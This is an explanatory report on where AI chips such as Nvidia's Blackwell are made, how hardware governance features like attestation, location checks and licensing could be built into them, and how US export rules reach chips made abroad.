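# Where AI chips are made and whether governance features can be built into them

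## How an AI chip is made and where a governance feature would be added

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or a Huawei Ascend. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of the world's chip output in 2023. But developers of the most capable models often need more than 100,000 of them at a time, which makes the chips an obvious place for governments to apply rules.

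The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Researchers and legislators have since proposed going further by adding functions to the chips' circuits or built-in software that let an outside party verify or limit how or where the owner uses them. The technical literature calls these governance features "hardware-enabled mechanisms". In December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to include one such proposal, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill.

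No single company makes a whole AI chip. One firm designs the circuit, another manufactures it, and several more supply memory or assemble the parts, often in different countries. A government can require a governance feature only from a company involved in making or selling the chip, so lawmakers need to know which company does each step and in which country. For example, a law requiring an extra circuit would need to apply to the firm that designs the chip, not the factory that manufactures it.

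### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* calls this approach "fabless," meaning that Nvidia owns no fabs, the factories that turn silicon wafers into chips. A company that runs fabs to make other companies' designs, such as Taiwan's TSMC, is called a foundry. Of Nvidia's roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 work in research and development.

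Engineers designing a Blackwell GPU, the generation that Nvidia began making in Arizona in October 2025, first describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Design software then turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Engineers have to include any counter, lock or encryption engine in the description, either by writing it themselves or by buying a ready-made block and wiring it in.

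Nvidia then sends the layout to TSMC, which converts it into masks. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and a modern processor needs dozens. The masks fix the circuit, so to change it later, the designer has to revise the layout and the foundry has to make new masks.

In the fab, machines project the masks' patterns onto silicon wafers, then etch and deposit material, building the chip layer by layer over some months. The foundry's recipe for this is called a process node. Node names such as "4-nanometre" once referred to a real dimension on the chip but now mostly mark a generation. Blackwell uses 4NP, a 4-nanometre-class process that TSMC customised for Nvidia. A layout drawn for one foundry's node will not work on another's, so a designer changing foundries must redo much of the physical design.

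A finished wafer holds many copies of the same rectangular circuit, each called a die. Testers touch probes to the dies to find the faulty ones. The working dies are then packaged, which for AI chips includes connecting them to memory. A Blackwell GPU joins two compute dies, each about as large as the printing equipment can expose at once, to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. AI models move so much data that a fast processor with ordinary memory would sit idle much of the time. The dies and the memory sit together on a slab of silicon wiring called an interposer. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS.

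Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported in mid-2026 that every Blackwell die from the Arizona fab still traveled about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, because all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was there. The memory came from SK Hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea and from Micron plants in Taiwan and Japan. The circuit boards beneath the interposer came mostly from Japan and Taiwan. American packaging plants for these parts will not start production before 2028.

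Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged GPUs on boards and build the boards into trays and racks. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as its contract manufacturers. Foxconn's new factory for this work is in Houston and Wistron's is in Fort Worth.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on small control processors inside the GPU, starts it up and manages it. Nvidia writes the firmware and keeps releasing new versions for years after the GPU is sold.

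### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

Nearly every governance feature depends on a chip producing messages that its owner cannot fake, which is done with digital signatures. A signer holds two matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that only the holder of the private key could have produced that code for that message. If someone alters the message, the check fails. A certificate is a signed message in which one party vouches that a public key belongs to a particular person or device.

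A chip needs its own private key to sign anything. Masks print the same pattern on every die, so manufacturers write the key in afterwards by permanently altering microscopic fuses in the silicon. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key "fused at the time of manufacturing", which is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how the security of the earlier H100 works. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), reports that only one dedicated security processor inside the H100 can read its key.

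Neither account names the factory or the workstation where this happens. Public designs give a fair idea. Caliptra is an open-source security block for data-centre chips, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the sequence:

1. A testing machine unlocks the blank chip, checks that it works and writes in the passwords that control its later stages.
2. The machine moves the chip into a manufacturing state and writes two more things into the fuses: a secret unique to that chip, and fingerprints of the public keys whose firmware the chip will accept.
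3. The chip generates a request for a certificate, and a sealed signing device on an isolated network approves it.
4. The machine moves the chip into its production state. The chip cannot go back.

CHIPS Alliance places all this at final test, after packaging, but lets the company building the chip choose the stage. This suggests that a Blackwell die made in Arizona gets its identity in Asia, if Nvidia does something similar. The location matters to any government that wants to supervise the step, because whoever runs the workstation might be able to copy the secrets. The specification for OpenTitan, another open-source project of this type, treats both the foundry and the packaging and test contractor as untrusted with device secrets, so a sealed appliance on the factory floor handles them. The scheme still assumes that the foundry and the contractor do not conspire.

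A chip's root of trust is the small protected part that holds the secret key and checks the firmware. It does two jobs that often come up in proposals for governance features.

Secure boot runs first when the chip gets power. Unalterable code in the silicon checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one. According to Gu and colleagues, a small security processor on the H100 starts first and verifies that Nvidia signed the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. Some boards also carry a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that performs its own check before this process begins. The owner of an H100 therefore cannot remove an unwanted function simply by writing new firmware without it.

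Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. During start-up, the H100 takes a fingerprint of each important piece of firmware and configuration, and derives a signing key from its fused secret and some of those fingerprints. When a customer's software requests a report, the GPU returns a signed one with up to 64 fingerprints. The software then follows a chain of certificates from that GPU up to Nvidia's master certificate, checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's published list of correct values.

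Every step of attestation depends on Nvidia, which signs the firmware, vouches for the keys, and decides which fingerprints count as correct. A regulator relying on attestation would have to trust the company or have its own key written into the chips at the factory.

### What the features would do

Proposals for governance features fall into three families. One is location verification, which is any check that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is, whether by inspection, declaration or timed signals. In the version that uses the chip itself, a server sends a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. This gives only a rough location, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that it could be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China. Each chip must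 sign with its own unique key, because otherwise one chip in Singapore could reply for a hundred that had gone elsewhere.

With offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid signed licence, which expires and can be delivered to the chip without an internet connection. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator issues a licence for a set amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another licence.

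The third family consists of meters and limits in the silicon. A meter counts the operations a chip performs, so that an auditor can tell roughly how much training someone has done. A limit might cap how many chips can exchange data at high speed, since the largest training runs need thousands of them working closely together. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 governance mechanisms, some of which need no change to the chip at all, and found three competing designs for a meter:

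- Engineers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the die, each able to disable the logic around it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this. By Ansari's figures, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.
- A separate "guarantee processor" could sit between the AI chip and the outside world and inspect everything that passes, with both chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This is the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Nobody has yet published what it would cost in speed.
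- Firmware could read the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already contain. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest, because engineers built those counters for debugging and a hostile owner could interfere with them.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as plausible but without a working prototype.

The table below lists the production steps for a Blackwell GPU with dies made in Arizona and shows where each governance feature would be added. The last column is partly inference, because the proposals more often describe what a feature would contain than which factory would install it.

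| Step | Who does it, and where | What could be added there |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Nvidia, with headquarters in California | Any on-die feature: meters, licence checks, encryption on links between chips, the root of trust itself |
| Masks | TSMC, chiefly in Taiwan | Nothing that is not in the layout; a last chance to inspect the layout |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, Arizona | Nothing that is not on the masks; a count of wafers for each customer |
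| Testing and key writing | TSMC or a test contractor, probably in Asia | The chip's identity key and certificate; the public key of a regulator or licensing body |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (Taiwan and Japan) | No proposal here uses it, though suppliers could withhold it |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | A guarantee processor beside the main dies; a tamper-proof enclosure |
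| Board and rack assembly | Foxconn (Houston), Wistron (Fort Worth) | A separate security chip; an enclosure around the board; an entry in a register of chips |
| Firmware | Nvidia, at any time, including after sale | Signed replies for location checks, usage reports, simple licence checks |

### What firmware can add, and what needs new silicon

For a legislator, the most useful distinction in this table is between the last row and the first. A firmware update can add a feature to chips that customers already own, but an on-die feature, which is made of circuits in the silicon itself, exists only in chips that a fab makes after the designer has included it.

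How much firmware can do depends on what the designer built into the silicon years earlier. Nvidia has added security functions gradually, starting with the Volta-generation V100, which authenticated its own firmware. The next generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper, the H100's generation, was the first to have a root of trust on the die and a start-up process that an outsider could check. An H100 or later chip therefore already has the parts it needs to sign a reply to a location server. O'Gara and colleagues argue that some governance features need no hardware changes and could be delivered as firmware or driver updates. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary functions, and that some firms sell operating licences that let them switch off parts of a chip remotely.

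Nvidia's engineers ran into the limits of firmware when they tried to add a "confidential" mode, which lets a customer run a model in someone else's data centre without the operator being able to read it. They first tried new firmware on the existing Ampere chips. This kept the customer's data secret but not the code, and it could not stop an attacker from tampering with either. The full version needed new circuits, which Nvidia added to the H100 late in its development.

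Encryption between chips developed the same way. The H100 could encrypt its traffic with the host computer's processor, but O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, judged that protecting the much faster NVLink connections between GPUs would probably need additional hardware. They wanted this encryption because a regulator who controls the keys could also control how many chips work together. Blackwell systems now encrypt NVLink traffic across up to eight GPUs. Nvidia added the feature because customers wanted to protect their models and data, not because a law required it. In Nvidia's own tests on a Blackwell system, confidential mode reduced output by between 1% and 7.5%, which suggests that such security circuits need not slow chips severely.

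Another weakness of firmware is that the owner has to install it. The GPU's main firmware comes bundled with Nvidia's driver, so an owner who keeps the old driver keeps the old firmware. An honest cloud company will update, if only to get bug fixes, but a smuggler has good reason not to. Expiring licences would solve this by forcing owners to update, as CNAS points out, but only for chips that leave the factory needing a licence. They would not help with chips smugglers already have, because the licence check would itself have to arrive as an update. CNAS also warns that commercial security functions generally do not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

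Newly designed chips can do better on both counts, but they would take years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop on-chip metering, and another four years for it to cover a large share of the world's AI computing power. On those figures, a programme that began in December 2026 would reach that share between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Every chip sold before the development work ended, in mid-2028 at the earliest, would lack the feature.

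### The designer's power and the foundry's

Foundries are a poor target for a mandate to add a meter, even though almost every chip passes through one, because a foundry cannot practically add a meter to a customer's chip. It receives a finished geometric pattern and checks that the pattern obeys the rules of its process, but this check does not require understanding what the circuit is for. Inserting a new block would mean rearranging wires and redoing the timing of everything nearby, and only the designer has the source files needed to do that. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that its own proposal would need substantial work from the leading accelerator designers.

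A foundry can refuse an order or report it. It knows who the customer is, how large the die is and how many wafers it has shipped. *The Closing Window* (2026) relies on this kind of knowledge in arguing that chipmaking should stay concentrated, since new chips are easier to track when they come from few places. A government with authority over the foundry could also forbid it to make any large AI chip whose design lacks an approved block.

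That would give the government leverage over designers in other countries, but the feature would be hard to verify, because a block can be on the die without being connected to anything. To know that the block controls the chip, an inspector needs the design files and some assurance that the masks match them and that nobody copied the keys at the test station. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, outside trust depends on a detailed investigation of design, manufacturing and key writing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and proposes opening the whole security system to public inspection, so that rival states could each check it themselves. Nvidia's present system is mostly proprietary, and Gu and colleagues had to work out how it functions from patents, forum posts and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip.

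A mandate also has to name the right companies. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could make chip monitoring a requirement for "chip manufacturers". Read literally, that means TSMC, which can refuse orders and report them but doesn't design the chips or sign their firmware. If a mandate is meant to get the circuit designed and the firmware signed, it has to apply to Nvidia and every other company that designs AI chips. The competitors Nvidia lists include AMD and Intel, cloud companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that design chips for their own use, and Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu in China.

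## Where advanced AI chips are made

Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft design competing AI chips, but they all pay TSMC to make them. Even Intel, which has its own fabs, used TSMC to make its Gaudi 3 accelerator. In December 2026, most of TSMC's advanced production was still in Taiwan, including all of its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips. New fabs in the United States and Japan will reduce Taiwan's share, but more slowly than one would expect from the size of the announced investments.

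### TSMC and its rivals

The industry calls chips that do computation "logic" chips, to distinguish them from memory chips, and calls the newest manufacturing processes the "leading edge". The leading edge has no agreed cutoff, but many analysts count every process below 10 nanometres, including some that date back to 2018.

The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 71% of all foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, followed by Samsung with about 7%. TSMC's share of leading-edge foundry work is higher. It is often quoted as 90%, though the number depends on what counts as leading-edge. These figures leave out the chips that Intel and Samsung make for themselves.

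TSMC's 2-nanometre process is its newest in volume production. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post on the company's 2026 technology symposium, describes production starting at the same time in two Taiwanese cities, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. It estimates capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but notes that other estimates go as high as 140,000.

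Samsung is the only company besides TSMC that makes leading-edge chips for outside customers in large numbers. Its advanced fabs are in South Korea, and it is building another in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it announced a $16.5 billion contract, and Elon Musk then identified the customer as Tesla. Tesla wants the Taylor fab to make its AI6 chip. Unlike TSMC, Samsung also makes HBM.

Intel began mass production of its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in October 2025, according to a news report reproduced in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The United States therefore already has a process roughly comparable to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Borecraft estimates that Intel's 18A fab could make at most about 40,000 wafers a month. But Intel has used 18A mainly for its own laptop and server processors.

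The newcomer is Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese companies set up in 2022 with large subsidies from the Japanese government and process technology from IBM. Its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, produced working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, and the company aims to start volume production in 2027.

### How production became so concentrated

In the early 1980s most chip companies designed their own chips and made them in their own fabs. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics company Philips. He planned to sell only manufacturing. Since TSMC had no products of its own, it had little reason to copy its customers' designs, and small firms could trust it with them. Engineers could then start a chip company without paying for a fab. Nvidia started in 1993 and has used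 TSMC since 1998.

The foundry model took time to produce a near-monopoly. Around 2001, more than 20 companies could still make the most advanced chips. Each new process needed more expensive machines, and a leading-edge fab now costs more than $20 billion. A company can recover that only by keeping the fab full. TSMC could fill its fabs with orders from hundreds of customers, while a firm making only its own chips had to sell enough of them to cover the whole cost. Higher volume also gave TSMC's engineers more wafers in which to find the causes of faults, which helped them improve the process.

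Other chipmakers dropped out or fell behind. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018. AMD moved its best processors to TSMC. Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late. By 2020 only TSMC and Samsung were making chips below 10 nanometres in quantity.

### Memory, packaging and lithography

Nvidia's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only three companies make the kind they use. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix earned well over half of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, while Samsung and Micron earned about a fifth each. SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana in 2028, but the memory chips it packages there would still come from its fabs in South Korea.

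Advanced packaging depends even more heavily on one company, TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a mask can print, and that he believed nobody else could. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report of the call, says TSMC is developing versions nine and 14 times that size. Larger packages let designers join more compute dies and memory stacks into one processor, so AI chip companies want them as soon as TSMC can supply them. Intel and the packaging contractors Amkor and ASE offer alternatives, but a designer can't simply move a finished product from one supplier to another.

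The tightest bottleneck is in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and every leading-edge logic fab outside China relies on them. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best older machines, so they can print much finer lines in a single exposure. A laser produces this light by vaporising tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Nikon and Canon still sell older types of lithography machine but gave up on EUV. ASML sold fewer than 50 EUV machines in each of 2024 and 2025.

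ASML has bottlenecks of its own. Its light sources come from a San Diego business it bought in 2013, and its mirrors come from the German company Zeiss. A competitor would also have to reproduce the light sources and mirrors.

EUV is the reason so few companies can make these chips, but Samsung and Intel buy the same machines as TSMC, so TSMC's lead over them must have another cause. Intel was the first to receive ASML's next version, High-NA, which prints finer detail, while TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030. Wei told analysts that adopting it later than competitors would not put TSMC at a disadvantage, because the technology would be mature by then and cheap enough for mass production.

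### Announced money and running fabs in Arizona

The largest attempt to move leading-edge production out of Taiwan is TSMC's campus in Phoenix. TSMC announced it in 2020 as a single $12 billion fab. By December 2022 the plan had grown to two fabs and about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022). The Biden administration then agreed to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. NIST, the US agency that runs the subsidy programme, lists three fabs and more than $65 billion in expected spending.

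According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), TSMC added $100 billion to its U.S. investment in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants. The department credited the second increase to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026.

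TSMC's official figure for its Arizona investment is $265 billion, which is preferable to the White House's $365 billion because TSMC would be spending the money. The higher figure dates from the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, where Wei announced an additional $100 billion and President Trump told the audience that this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC corrected him within hours. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the total was still $265 billion, because Wei had been referring to money he had already mentioned in July. A White House official nevertheless repeated the higher figure, and some coverage counted the money as new, including Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026).

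Even that is a plan, much of it for plants with no opening date. Only one of the 12 facilities was making chips in December 2026:

| Facility | Process | Status in late 2026 | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4-nanometre | Running | 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3-nanometre | Built; equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2-nanometre and A16, a refinement of it | Under construction; equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
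| Fab 4 | 2-nanometre and A16 | Site preparation | No firm date |
| Fab 5 | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |
| Six further facilities | Mostly unannounced | Planned | No date |

The dates in the last column have moved in both directions. In 2022 TSMC promised 3-nanometre chips from Fab 2 in 2026, while NIST's page lists 2028. The current target is about a year later than TSMC's original date and a year earlier than NIST's. It leaves little slack, because a company can need up to a year after installing equipment to qualify the production lines and increase output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). On the same timing, Fab 3 might start production in the second half of 2028.

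Fab 1 has got past its early difficulties. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the fab was increasing production and contributing to TSMC's profits. TSMC has not published the fab's current output, but its 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, less than a quarter of Borecraft's estimate for the 2-nanometre process alone in Taiwan.

A fab of that size could still make a large number of AI chips. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of Blackwell's, and each GPU uses two. Even if half the dies were faulty, 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough for 300,000 GPUs, or three of the 100,000-chip clusters that leading AI developers use. But Nvidia shares the fab with Apple and AMD. Deutscher reports that at the December ceremony, Apple's Tim Cook said the number of Apple chips made there would pass 100 million by the end of the year, and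 AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of Arizona-made processors. Neither figure is a count of AI chips, and phone processors are much smaller than Blackwell dies, so many more fit on a wafer.

TSMC's Arizona site makes one of the main AI chips, Nvidia's Blackwell. In July 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported the site's first output of the GB300, an improved Blackwell. *輝達首批美國生產 GB300 晶片台積電 Fab 21 下線，但還要運回台灣封裝* (TechNews, 2026) confirms that the GB300 uses the 4-nanometre process. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and newer AI chips from AMD and Amazon need a 3-nanometre process, so Fab 1 cannot make them, and Fab 2 will not be ready for most of another year.

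Taiwanese law may keep TSMC's Arizona plants behind its plants in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, Taiwan's parliament barred TSMC in spring 2025 from taking its most advanced process abroad and required government approval for its foreign investments. TSMC expects to start volume production of A14, the generation after 2-nanometre, in Taiwan in 2028, which would free it to make 2-nanometre and A16 chips in Arizona. TSMC has also said that the Arizona campus will eventually make A14 chips, but under the law it would first need a newer process running in Taiwan.

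GB300 dies from Arizona still fly to Taiwan for packaging, as earlier Blackwell dies did. In Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the company aims to have CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029. TSMC has a second route through Amkor, an American contractor. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that the companies signed an agreement in June to expand packaging and testing in the United States. Until one of these routes opens, closing the packaging plants in Taiwan would also stop the supply of finished AI chips made with Arizona dies.

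### The 2032 forecast

In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group published a forecast of where the world's chip fabs would be in 2032. For logic below 10 nanometres, they expected the United States to go from nothing to more than a quarter of world capacity in ten years:

| Region | Share in 2022 | Forecast for 2032 | Developments since the forecast |
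|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% | TSMC is building more advanced plants there than abroad |
| United States | 0% | 28% | Larger TSMC plan; Intel's 18A running; Intel's Ohio fabs delayed to 2030 or later |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% | Samsung is building in Texas |
| Europe | 0% | 6% | Intel cancelled its planned German fabs in 2025 |
| Japan | 0% | 5% | Rapidus pilot line; TSMC plans 3-nanometre output in 2028 |
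| China | 0% | 2% | Production by SMIC, mainly for Huawei |

The US figure for 2022 is zero partly because of where the cut-off falls. Intel was making processors in Oregon and Arizona at the time, but on a process it had originally called 10-nanometre, which just missed the category.

TSMC's American plan has grown from $65 billion to $265 billion since the forecast, but its current round of building will not by itself bring its American share to 28%. AI demand has led TSMC to build faster in Taiwan too. Wei said in October 2026 that over the next few years the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The foreign plants would be between 28% and 32% of the total, and some of them will be outside the United States. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), for example, reports plans for a 3-nanometre fab in Kumamoto, Japan. TSMC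 also starts with nearly all of its advanced capacity in Taiwan.

The number of plants is a crude measure, because plants differ in size and some package chips rather than make them. Wei gave a better measure in April 2025, when the planned investment was $165 billion. He said about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would be in Arizona once the campus was complete. He gave no completion date, and the 30% excludes the older 3- to 7-nanometre fabs in Taiwan that the forecast includes.

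Intel could make up the difference. If its 18A fab reached 40,000 wafers a month while TSMC's 2-nanometre fabs made 90,000, Intel would have about 31% of the two companies' combined newest capacity, all of it in the United States. The American share could therefore reach the forecast through laptop and server processors while nearly all AI chips still came from Taiwan. The 6% forecast for Europe now looks too high because its main leading-edge project, Intel's fabs in Magdeburg, was cancelled. The 5% forecast for Japan looks more likely than it did in 2024, provided Rapidus or the Kumamoto fab stays on schedule.

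### Concentration by country, by company and by input

Chipmaking can be concentrated in a few countries or a few companies, or it can depend on an input that only one supplier can provide. Any one of these can change without affecting the others, and each matters differently to a government that wants leverage over chipmakers.

TSMC's production has spread to more countries while customers have come to depend more on the company. Its share of foundry revenue rose from about 61% at the end of 2023 to about 71% in the third quarter of 2025, and over the same period it opened its first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto. Both trends may continue. Wei said in October that TSMC was considering sites in Texas and was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Musk's companies plan to build. He was flexible about the form a partnership might take but insisted that TSMC would have to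 operate the factory.

Moving orders to Samsung would affect concentration differently from moving them to Intel. If Nvidia moved an order from Hsinchu to Samsung's fabs in South Korea, it would depend less on TSMC, but the chips would still come from East Asia. If it moved an order from TSMC's Arizona fab to Intel's, a different company would make the chips in the same state. Rapidus would add a new company and, for leading-edge logic, a new country.

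Governments that pay for fabs at home become less dependent on Taiwan but remain just as dependent on one Dutch company, ASML, because each new fab in Phoenix, Taylor or Chitose needs its EUV machines. Memory is slightly less concentrated, with three suppliers, but SK Hynix's Indiana plant will add a location but no new supplier. Packaging could change sooner. Once Amkor's or TSMC's American packaging plant opens, a GPU could go from blank wafer to finished package without leaving the United States, though most of its memory would still come from Asia.

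## How a government can bind chips made in another country

An Nvidia GPU packaged in Taiwan can go straight to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. American law can reach it only through some other connection, such as the company that sells it or the machines used to make it. The type of connection matters more as production spreads, because only some rules would still apply if a fab moved to another country.

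### Export licences and their conditions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department decide which goods need a licence, and for which destinations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and gives each type of controlled product a classification number, such as 3A090 for powerful AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them.

The main test for 3A090 is a chip's total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be shipped to China. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

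The seller applies to BIS for a license and names the buyer and the final user. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, then refuses the license, grants it, or grants it with conditions. A condition might forbid resale or require regular reports on where the chips are. Wilfully breaking a condition is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. BIS could also make a governance feature a condition without a new law from Congress, for example by licensing a sale only if the chips respond to location checks.

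However, BIS can impose a condition only through a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule extended the licence requirement for AI chips to almost every country, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sales to an ordinary German cloud company therefore generally need no licence, and without one BIS cannot impose its condition.

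Nvidia can also set its own terms for foreign companies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a new requirement in late November for "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Because this requirement is a contract term, Nvidia could also drop it.

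Moving the fab would hardly affect licensing, which depends on what the chip is and where it is going. If anything, a move to Arizona would make the law simpler to apply, since BIS has authority over anything that leaves the country. But export law does not cover a chip that stays in an American data centre, wherever it was made.

### The foreign direct product rule

When TSMC ships a chip from Taiwan to China, nothing leaves the United States. BIS reaches the sale through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. In the version for AI chips, which BIS introduced in October 2022 and broadened a year later, a shipment needs a licence if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

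1. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the control list?
2. Is it the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is?
3. Is it going to China, to one of the other countries BIS has named, or to a company with its headquarters in China?

The second question excludes few chips, because chip designers almost everywhere use software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, and leading-edge fabs use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which are also American. The rule binds whoever ships the chip, even if that company has no office in the United States.

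BIS showed how strong this power is in May 2020, when it wrote a version of the rule aimed at Huawei. TSMC was then making Huawei's best phone processors in Taiwan. It could not operate its Taiwanese fabs without American equipment and spare parts, so the rule could bind it even though it had no fab running in Arizona. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping in September.

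Because the rule applies wherever chips are made with American tools, it would still cover an order moved from Hsinchu to Kumamoto or to Samsung's fabs in South Korea. It would be ineffective only at a fab that had replaced its American tools, or whose government protected it from the consequences of ignoring BIS. China's SMIC makes Ascend chips for Huawei despite the rule, and BIS cannot send inspectors into its fabs without Beijing's consent.

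### The foundry as a checkpoint

The 2020 rule barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei but did not help it recognise Huawei's orders when they came in another company's name.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC through front companies. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each.

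BIS answered in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule. Until then a foundry could largely accept a customer's description of a chip. The new rule reversed the burden: when a foundry or packaging company ships a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre-class process or anything newer, it must presume that the chip is a 3A090 data-centre processor and needs a licence wherever 3A090 does. The presumption falls away in three situations:

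- BIS has approved the chip's designer, as it has Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries got a temporary version of this status, on condition that foundries report their dealings with them to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.
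- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit at these companies rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a package reaches 30 billion transistors with about 305 square millimetres of silicon. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor, is well below the 30 billion threshold with 19 billion transistors, while Blackwell exceeds it with 208 billion.

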